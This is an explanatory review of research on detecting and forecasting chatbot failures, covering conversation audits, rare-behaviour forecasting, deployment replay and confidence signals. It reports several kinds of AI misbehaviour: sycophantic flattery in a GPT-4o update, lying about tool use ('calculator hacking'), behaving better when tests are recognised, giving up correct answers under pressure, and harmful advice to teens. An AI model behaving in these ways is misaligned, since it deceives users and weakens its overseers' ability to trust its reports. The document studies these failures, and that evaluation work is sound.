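| Acting too early | The user wants a batch of medicine quarantined only after a formal order. The model writes the quarantine plan without one. |
| Misreading a reference | "It" means a refund request from much earlier, but the model takes it to mean a more recent request. |

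To find out how much these mechanisms explain, the team labelled another 1,875 conversations that it hadn't used to define them. It found a substantive problem in 1,354 of these conversations, and 643 of those problems (47.5%) matched one of the six mechanisms. The others were mainly hallucinations, tool failures, lack of specialist knowledge, and problems with safety or refusals, which can also occur in a single reply. Fixing only the weaknesses specific to long conversations would therefore leave more than half of the problems in place.

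Problems appeared in 72.2% of the 1,875 conversations in the audit, but these came from a pool the team had already filtered for likely problems, so the audit can't show how often the chatbot fails.

Ye and colleagues then wrote 209 artificial conversations in Chinese based on the six mechanisms, to test each one separately. GPT-5.5 did best, but met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. The team picked these tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so this figure doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.5 fails in practice. More reasoning raised the average score of every model family that allowed a comparison by 7 to 14 points, but helped least with acting too early.

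One smaller test bears on whether a model's own earlier replies cause its later errors. Models were better at remembering passing remarks, such as the one about the cat, when those replies stayed in the context, but better at tracking changed values when the replies were removed. Deleting a chatbot's old replies would prevent some failures and cause others.

### Researchers posing as teenagers

Researchers can create conversations themselves instead of waiting for users to donate logs. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts as three invented 13-year-olds and held conversations about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. They used a list of 20 prompts for each one and recorded conversations of up to two hours. They then repeated the prompts on a larger scale to get the 1,200 replies mentioned earlier, and the group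 rated just over half of those as harmful.

Associated Press reporters reviewed over three hours of conversations with ChatGPT. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), ChatGPT typically warned against risky behaviour but then gave detailed, personalised plans for it. A test that checked only for a warning would have passed many of these replies.

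This method has an advantage over donated logs because the researchers choose the prompts before they know how the chatbot will respond. They can also repeat each prompt to see how much the replies vary by chance. The 1,200 replies to 60 prompts are good evidence of how the chatbot responds to those prompts, but they show little about what teenagers usually write. The researchers chose topics on which a failure would be serious, and the campaign group that wrote the prompts also judged the replies.

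The group's 44% figure for self-harm doesn't contradict the 9.9% in the Stanford logs, because the invented teenagers followed a script designed to test the chatbot's safeguards, while the real users were describing their own thoughts.

### How common are failures in ordinary use?

None of these records gives a base rate of failure, because they all start from conversations that somebody expected or already knew to be bad. To estimate the rate, researchers would need people to judge a random sample of all conversations, including those that nobody complained about.

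Some published figures can be mistaken for base rates of failure. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthropic that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are about emotional support, advice or companionship. This is how common the topic is, and most of those conversations may have gone well. They also cite a search of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The search could only find people already in treatment whose psychiatrist had written about the chatbot.

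Complaints would be a poor substitute for a random sample. Suppose users complain about 1% of conversations, and all the complaints are justified. The failure rate is then 2% if they complain about half of all failures, but 20% if they complain about one in twenty. A cat owner who doesn't know that lilies are toxic has no reason to complain when a model recommends them. All 19 people in the Stanford study expressed affection for the chatbots they later reported as harmful.

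AI companies have the logs needed for a better estimate. Moore and colleagues recommend that the companies share anonymised records of harmful conversations with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. They also warn against trusting percentages based only on automatic labelling. Even a very low rate could affect many people, because a tiny share of all chatbot users can still amount to hundreds of thousands, as Mehta and colleagues point out.

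## Can rare failures be forecast before a model is released?

Developers can forecast some rare failures before release, but ordinary testing usually misses them because a test is so much smaller than a deployment. Suppose a model fails once in a million queries. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 tests is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. If users then send a billion queries, the developer should expect about 1,000 failures.

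A model can pass every test before release and still fail many times once it is widely used. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion queries would produce 300,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

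### Measuring how close each query comes to failure

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it will show a particular behaviour. This distinguishes a query that draws a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries from one that does so once in a billion. Both would nearly always pass an ordinary test, which records only whether one reply to the query was bad.

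Researchers can estimate how likely a model is to behave badly by sampling many replies and counting the bad ones. If the behaviour is writing one specific sentence, they can instead multiply the probabilities the model gives to each token of that sentence, which takes less computation. For example, a sentence of three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.001. Researchers can use this method to measure a chance of one in a million without generating a million replies.

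Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will contain more extreme ones. To forecast how high the largest probabilities will be, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, which shows that the largest of many random numbers tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three distributions. They assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies here. In its upper tail, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the expected largest value by about the same amount.

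Probabilities can't keep rising by equal amounts, because they can't exceed 1. The researchers therefore convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and a probability of 0.5 has a score of 0.37. As p approaches 1, the score rises without limit. If the Gumbel assumption is right, the highest scores should lie close to a straight line:

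score(n) = c + d · ln n

Here score(n) is the score that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to a larger n, and convert the resulting score back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−score)).

For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth-highest score marks the top 1 in 100, and the highest marks the top 1 in 1,000. If the line runs through probabilities of one in a million and one in 10,000 at these points, then c is −3.44 and d is 0.176, so the score rises by about 0.41 with each tenfold increase in n:

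| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% | Forecast |

If the developer asks each of the 1,000 test queries once, the chance of seeing even one bad reply is below 1 in 5,000. But among 100,000 similar queries, the developer should expect the worst one to get a bad reply about 1 in 60 times it is asked.

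A deployment can be risky even if each query is unlikely to get a bad reply, because small chances add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%.

### How accurate are these forecasts?

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous information. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological topics. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, where the behaviour was writing one specific harmful sentence. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, all from 2024.

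The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some of the other forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line forecasts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

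In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 replies per query and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases. A reply can contain a key term without giving usable instructions, so the count only approximates harm.

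The method also worked when users had no bad intentions. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would accept a temporary shutdown. The forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. But a model's choice between two options may not match what it does in an open conversation.

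The forecast assumes, above all, that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries. This may not hold, because users who want harmful information change their approach when it fails, and a new product may attract users with different questions. The forecast also depends on only ten scores, so another sample of test queries could give a noticeably different line. The largest deployment in these experiments was a simulated one of 500,000 queries, so forecasts for billions of queries extend the line much further than the experiments tested.

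### What would the failure look like?

To fix a rare failure, developers need examples of it and an estimate of its probability. Earlier research concentrated on the estimate. According to Jones and colleagues, Wu and Hilton (2024) used artificially generated prompts to forecast how often a particular token would be a model's most probable next token. More recently, Angell and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal numbers to make a harmful behaviour more common, then corrected for the alteration.

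This correction is called importance sampling. Suppose an altered model swears in half of its replies, and the original model is, on average, 0.00002 times as likely to produce each of those swearing replies. The original then swears in about 0.5 × 0.00002 of its replies, or 1 in 100,000. The estimate is reliable only if the altered model swears in the same ways as the original.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, compare methods for producing such examples. If p(y) is the probability of a reply y, and p(S) is the probability that a reply shows the behaviour S, then y should appear among the examples with probability

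p_S(y) = p(y) / p(S)

For instance, if a model swears in 1 in 10,000 replies, a particular swearing reply with a probability of 1 in a million should make up 1% of the examples of swearing.

To measure the true probabilities, the researchers used a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to generate 50 million replies to each of 20 real user prompts, a billion in total. They looked for seven behaviours that a program can recognise from the text alone, such as swearing, mentioning goblins, or repeating a word three times in a row. They then chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

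Each method builds a sampler, a program that should show the behaviour in at least 10% of its replies. The benchmark counts how many replies the method must generate or process to build the sampler, and compares the sampler's examples with the real ones in two ways:

forward KL = average of ln(p_S(y) / q_S(y)) over real examples

reverse KL = average of ln(q_S(y) / p_S(y)) over the sampler's examples

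Here q_S(y) is the probability of y among the sampler's examples. Both numbers are 0 for a perfect sampler. Forward KL is high when the sampler misses real kinds of failure, and reverse KL is high when it produces failures that are unlikely from the model. Suppose 90% of a model's swearing replies are one insult and 10% are one song lyric. A sampler that produces only the insult has a reverse KL of 0.11, which is low because its examples are realistic. Its forward KL would be infinite, but the benchmark limits each reply's contribution to 50 before weighting it by the reply's probability, which gives 4.9.

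No method gave accurate results with little compute. Telling the model in a system prompt to show the behaviour takes little compute, but the examples stopped improving much after about 100,000 generated or processed replies. Fine-tuning the model on real examples matched the system prompt only after about a million replies. When one prompt asked what "get sandbagged" means, the model's real swearing replies explained the phrase in coarse language, as did the fine-tuned model's. A model with a system prompt swore at the user instead, and one with altered internal numbers produced gibberish.

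Fine-tuning is hard to beat because it learns from genuine examples, but finding them can require a huge number of replies. If a behaviour appears once in 100,000 replies, a million replies contain only about ten examples. Several other training methods try to reduce this work by learning from the sampler's own replies, which should contain more examples as the sampler improves. For the rarest behaviours, these methods often found too few examples to learn from. They also couldn't learn from partial success, because a reply either contains swearing or doesn't. Many earlier studies used a graded score that rewards near misses, and few checked whether their methods beat plain fine-tuning.

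The methods did even worse on two more complex behaviours, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a body, which a language model had to judge. Prompting and altering internal numbers also worked poorly on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Training was too expensive to test at that size.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

All these methods require somebody to name the behaviour in advance. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic. The fault was easy to find once people used the model, but no test before release was designed to measure it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

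Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding and general conversation, and ran safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old model. These results looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and decided to trust the users' positive response.

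OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A larger trial would probably not have helped, because if people prefer a model that agrees with them, more ratings only measure that preference more precisely. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, so similar preferences shaped both the model and the trial. In an early assessment, OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial by itself. Its post describes no experiment that separates their effects.

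Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight and to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted that there was an easy fix for sycophancy.

### Replaying real conversations

A test made from ordinary conversations can include situations that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI first described such a method in December 2025. In June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reported how well the method's forecasts matched later failure rates.

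The researchers pick random points in recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's next reply and everything after it, and have the new model write that reply instead. GPT-5 Thinking then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast. After release, the same check on the new model's real conversations shows how accurate the forecast was. Some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, were:

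| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to search. These rates are closer to base rates than any rates from the records of harmful conversations, because the researchers sampled conversations at random. But they cover only conversations that OpenAI could use for research, and they depend on an automatic grader.

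The typical forecast across several GPT-5 models was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Forecasts based on replayed conversations got the direction of the change right in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, got it right in 7, about what chance would give. OpenAI warns in its documentation for GPT-5.4 that error rates on these prompts don't represent average use.

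However, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat this assumption, but the results didn't support that. Their method was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours their method because it includes only behaviours for which a forecast of no change was wrong by at least that much, and nobody knows before release which behaviours those will be.

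The GPT-5.4 figures come from forecasts made after the model's release. The researchers registered their first forecasts in March 2026, then improved the method and replaced them in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This should reproduce its actual rates, but for some behaviours it didn't, so the test setup must have differed from the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Such a copy is hard to build when a model uses tools, because web pages and files change and an unreleased model could damage them. For coding tasks, the researchers had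 another language model imitate the tools' responses. With enough information about the original session, the imitation was so realistic that a model asked to pick out the real session was right only about half the time.

Replayed conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of the examples in each group of traditional tests.

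Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, but they can replay public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

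The method currently replaces only one reply, so the new model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

OpenAI says the method also can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for this oversampling.

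## Which outward signs warn of a bad reply?

To warn about a particular reply, a program needs evidence from that conversation, because an overall failure rate of 3 in 1,000 doesn't identify which three replies are bad. Much of this evidence is available without looking inside the network: the probabilities of the tokens, the model's stated confidence, its consistency when asked again, another model's assessment, and the user's reaction. All of these signals predict bad replies better than chance in some tests, but they miss many errors and raise many false alarms.

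### The user's message

The earliest sign appears before the model writes anything. As a model reads the user's message, it computes how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) tested whether these probabilities predict that the model will misread idioms, metaphors and similar expressions. For example, in "The cook spilled the beans on the floor", the cook dropped actual beans, but a model may conclude that the cook revealed a secret.

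The main measure is surprisal, −log2 p, where p is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. A small classifier is trained to predict from surprisal and three related measures whether the model will misinterpret the expression. The method takes little extra computation because the model has to read the message anyway, but it works only if the provider reveals these probabilities.

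Mi and colleagues report the results as F1, which combines precision (the share of warnings that are correct) with recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

For models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, F1 for detecting errors on idioms and metaphors never exceeded 50%. A detector scores 50% if, for example, it catches half of the errors and half of its warnings are false alarms. This is still an improvement on simpler measures, such as the average log-probability, which mostly scored 0. But the best results usually required somebody to mark the idiom or metaphor in advance.

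The scores for smaller models are much higher but less informative. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, almost every method, including the simple ones, scored 98.9% on sentences that may use "glass" to mean wine. A program that always gives a warning would get the same score if the model were wrong 98% of the time.

### The probability of the reply

Once the model has replied, a program can also use the probabilities of the reply's tokens. Their product shrinks with every extra token, so researchers usually measure confidence by the geometric mean. For example, a reply of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a confidence of 0.6. Chen and colleagues used the same formula for their training reward. Perplexity, another common measure, is 1 divided by the geometric mean. Either measure takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the probabilities.

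According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the measure still depends on the length of the reply and doesn't separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about meaning. A model asked for the capital of France may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Each wording then has a fairly low probability, although the model isn't uncertain about the answer.

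### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, try to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both false and arbitrary. Their method compares the meanings of several answers to the same question. In their example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

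The program first runs the same question through the model ten times, at a temperature of 1 so that the answers can vary. It then groups two answers together if each implies the other, given the question, as with "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris." The program uses another language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, to check whether one answer implies another. It only has to compare each new answer with one member of each existing group.

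The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ_c P(c) · ln P(c)

P(c) is the estimated probability that an answer has meaning c. The program calculates it by adding up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescaling the totals to sum to 1. If the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the program can use each group's share of the ten answers instead, which worked about as well.

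Suppose the ten answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1. With the simpler version, the result is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning and reaches its maximum, ln 10 or about 2.30 nats, when all ten have different meanings. If the program counted wordings instead of meanings, ten different ways of saying "Paris" would also give 2.30.

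Semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty about a question, so it can't show which of several answers is wrong. In the example it is 0.90 whether the user sees the majority answer or the odd one out. Self-consistency, a simpler measure, is the share of repeated answers that match the one the user sees, so it would be 0.6 for the majority answer and 0.1 for the odd one out.

Both measures take a lot of computation. The model has to write ten repeats in addition to the reply itself. Grouping the repeats takes 18 checks if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ, though a much smaller model can do the checks. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) rates the amount of computation as medium for semantic entropy and low to medium for asking a model for its confidence.

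Longer replies need an extra step, because two paragraphs rarely mean exactly the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues split short biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then compared the claim with three new answers to each question. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

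In the main experiments, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping by meaning and 0.70 for P(True). P(True) has the model judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence. These figures are dated, since the models were Llama 2, Falcon and an early Mistral. P(True) also seemed to improve as models got larger, so it may not do worse than semantic entropy on current ones.

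### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model has learned a common misconception from its training text, it may give the same false answer ten times, and the entropy will be 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and say the method doesn't cover systematic errors of reasoning either. But it can work even when all the answers are wrong, if they differ. When DeepSeek-V3 counted the Ds in its own name, its wrong answers varied between 2 and 3, which would have raised the entropy.

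The method can also raise a false alarm when answers differ only in how much detail they give. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". Because the year alone doesn't imply the full date, the program put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

### How faulty scoring inflated the results

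To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many studies used ROUGE for this, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. If the reference is "1998" and the model answers "BSkyB launched its digital service in October 1998", one of the answer's eight words matches, which gives a score of 0.22. A study using the usual threshold of 0.3 would count this correct answer as a hallucination.

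*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with human judgement on 200 answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as wrong were actually wrong, versus 74% for GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge. Both caught 96% of the real errors. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two disagreed, so it probably exaggerates how often ROUGE is wrong in general.

These mistakes make some detectors look better than they are. ROUGE tends to mark long answers as wrong, so a detector that responds only to length will often match ROUGE's labels. On questions from Google searches, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 for a Mistral model when ROUGE supplied the labels, but only 0.584 when GPT-4o-mini did. (This is a drop of 31%. The paper gives 45.9% because it divides by the lower number.) Semantic entropy's AUROC usually fell much less.

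The table shows average AUROC on three question sets with GPT-4o-mini's labels, when the models had seen five example answers:

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Average length of repeated answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of a single answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

Semantic entropy was only slightly better than measuring answer length, because these models' wrong answers tended to be longer. For Llama, it was also no better than perplexity, although it requires generating ten more answers. GPT-4o-mini labeled refusals as hallucinations, so a detector got credit for flagging "I don't know", which isn't a false statement.

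Newer comparisons are no more encouraging. In one set of results in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70, the probability of the reply 0.68, and stated confidence 0.58. In another, semantic entropy scored 0.46, with a margin of error that just included 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Research on uncertainty in language models is "still largely heuristic", according to the 2026 survey. A developer can't assume a method will work on a new model or kind of question without testing it there.

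### Asking the model how confident it is

The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is, from 0 to 100. This adds only a few tokens and works with any chatbot, but the number may not match the model's real accuracy. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort answers into K groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_k (n_k / N) · |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

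Here n_k is the number of answers in group k, and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and another 50 with 60% confidence, of which 56% are right. The gaps are 20 and 4 points, so the calibration error is 12 points.

A poorly calibrated signal can still be useful. If a model's stated confidence were 99% for every correct answer and 95% for every wrong one, it would be badly overconfident about its errors, but the scores would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, giving an AUROC of 1. A developer could also correct a consistent bias. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 70% of the time, the program can report 70% instead.

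That correction can fail when the conversation continues. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked models factual questions and then tried to persuade them to change their answers. These are the calibration errors, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions:

| Measure of confidence | First answer | After persuasion |
|---|---|---|
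| Probability of the reply | 6.4 | 26.4 |
| Self-consistency | 19.8 | 28.1 |
| P(True) | 22.9 | 32.5 |
| Stated confidence | 22.0 | 41.7 |

The probability of the reply was fairly well calibrated for first answers, but after persuasion it was less well calibrated than stated confidence had been at the start. The model often gave up a correct answer and was then too confident in the wrong one. On average across three question sets, it had switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose. But the effect varies between models. For Gemma 2 9B, the error of stated confidence on the same trivia questions rose only from 26.4 to 30.9.

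Confidence can also be misleading when the user is helpful. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, gave models one clue at a time about a secret object or city. For example, a model told that a city is inland and in tropical Southeast Asia had to guess its name (Bogor, in Indonesia) and estimate its confidence. Ideally, the model's confidence would start low and rise as the clues ruled out other answers.

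Llama 3.1 70B guessed the city correctly in 19% of turns, but its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 66 points on average, and its P(True) differed by 80. This may be partly because the models became more confident without learning anything. Replacing a clue with an empty exchange, in which the assistant asks whether this is a valid hint and the user says yes, raised Qwen2.5 72B's P(True) in the city game from 52% to 67%.

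Llama 3.1 70B's error in the city game fell to 5 points when the researchers asked whether the clues ruled out every other answer, rather than whether the guess was true. With this question, an empty exchange lowered the model's confidence instead of raising it. The improvement was much smaller for some other models, and the question suits guessing games better than tasks such as giving advice. Both multi-turn studies used open models released in 2024, and no known study has repeated their tests on 2026 models.

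### A second model as judge

Another model can read the conversation and judge the latest reply. It may detect a contradiction that the first model repeats every time, but two models trained on similar text may share misconceptions. The judge also adds cost because it has to reread the conversation after every reply. At $5 per million tokens, roughly the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one 2025 study, reading 2,000 tokens costs one cent.

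*Towards Robust Dialogue Breakdown Detection* by Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025) tested language models on data from a later round of the dialogue breakdown competition. The judge had to give a reason, a verdict and a confidence score, and its verdicts were more careful when it gave the reason first. The correct label was "breakdown" if at least half of the human annotators had chosen breakdown or possible breakdown.

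The best earlier classifiers, trained specifically for this task, correctly classified 77.9% of English messages and 76.7% of Japanese ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 82.7% and 81.3% with only a description of the task. More elaborate prompts, in which the model first invented similar conversations, raised this to 85.5% and 89.0%. But the researchers tried those prompts on only a tenth of the data, which included about 200 English messages, and with so few a difference of a few points can easily be due to chance.

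These scores would not carry over to ordinary use, where breakdowns are presumably much rarer. The published results imply that about two thirds of the English messages were breakdowns, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the simple prompt, caught about nine in ten of these but also flagged about a third of the acceptable messages. If only 5% of replies were breakdowns, nearly nine in ten warnings from a judge with the same error rates would be wrong. Some of these false alarms would be borderline cases, since the human annotators often disagree.

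Ghassel and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check every reply and call a larger model only when it finds a problem. The small model takes less than a second per reply. Its accuracy was 81.5% in English, close to that of much larger models, but only 67.9% in Japanese.

The small model was also tested on records of phone calls to customer service systems, about a third of which had failed. It classified 67.2% of the calls correctly, no better than a program that never gives a warning. Accuracy is a poor measure here because such a program misses every failed call. Judging by its scores, the small model caught about three quarters of the failed calls, though half of its warnings were false alarms.

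### What the user does next

A call counts as failed in the phone records if the caller hung up early or was transferred to a person. This label is easy to record and requires no annotators. But callers may hang up for unrelated reasons, such as someone at the door, or finish a call that didn't help.

Users can show that something is wrong by rephrasing a request, correcting the model or complaining. Khaziev, Shahid and colleagues (2022), in *FPI*, used such signs to find errors in a voice assistant. In one example, a user asks the assistant to open the garage door, it replies that it can't find a "garbage" door, and the user repeats the request. A program can treat the second request as good evidence that the first one failed.

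Khaziev and colleagues trained a program to identify whether each request to an assistant had succeeded and, if not, which part of the assistant, such as speech recognition, had caused the error. Given only the request and the response, the program had an average F1 of 33.1%. Adding the turns before and after raised this to 40.3%. The researchers attribute the gain to feedback such as users rephrasing their requests, though some of it may come from the earlier turn. With technical logs and further training, the program reached 53.5%, not far below the 57.4% of an ordinary human annotator. These results come from an older kind of assistant that used separate components to carry out short commands.

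User behaviour reveals some failures better than others. Someone following a chatbot's advice on fixing a garage door will notice if the door stays shut, but a cat owner whose chatbot recommends lilies may not know that they are poisonous to cats. Complaints can also be mistaken. A user who insists that 7 times 8 is 54 sounds much like one correcting a real error, so a program that treats every objection as a failure would encourage the model to give in even when it is right.

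Even a justified complaint comes only after the user has read the reply. The assistant can usually try again after misunderstanding a command, but a user who was told the wrong dose of a medicine may already have taken it.

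## Which signs inside the model warn of a bad reply?

Researchers can look for signs of a bad reply in a model's internal numbers before it writes the first word, whereas a user can complain only after the reply. They do this with probes, small classifiers that use these numbers to estimate whether a reply is bad or will be. Probes take very little compute to run, and in some tests they detect false statements much better than the outward signals do. But a probe may stop working when the subject, the model or the kind of falsehood changes.

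### Building a probe

To build a probe, researchers collect examples of good and bad replies and run the model on each one. They record the residual stream at one layer and one token position, often the last token of the reply. In a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this internal state is a list of about 4,000 numbers. A program then chooses a weight for each number. If h is the state and w is the list of weights, the probe's score is

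score = w_1 · h_1 + w_2 · h_2 + … + b

where b is a constant that puts the threshold at zero. The weights define a direction in the space of possible states, and the score measures how far along that direction a state lies. Mathematicians call this projecting the state onto the direction. A logistic function turns the score into a probability of failure:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

The simplest choice for w is the average state of the bad replies minus the average state of the good ones. Suppose each state has only two numbers. Two good replies have the states (1, 1) and (5, 5), which average (3, 3), and two bad ones have (3, 1) and (7, 5), which average (5, 3). The difference is (2, 0). The table compares it with another choice of weights, leaving out b:

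| Reply | State | Score with w = (2, 0) | Score with w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Good | (5, 5) | 10 | 0 |
| Bad | (3, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| Bad | (7, 5) | 14 | 2 |

With the difference of averages, one good reply scores higher than one bad reply, so the AUROC is 0.75. This method gives the second number zero weight because its average is the same in both groups. But subtracting the second number from the first cancels variation that the groups share, so the weights (1, −1) separate the groups perfectly. Logistic regression can find such combinations because it adjusts all the weights together to fit the examples.

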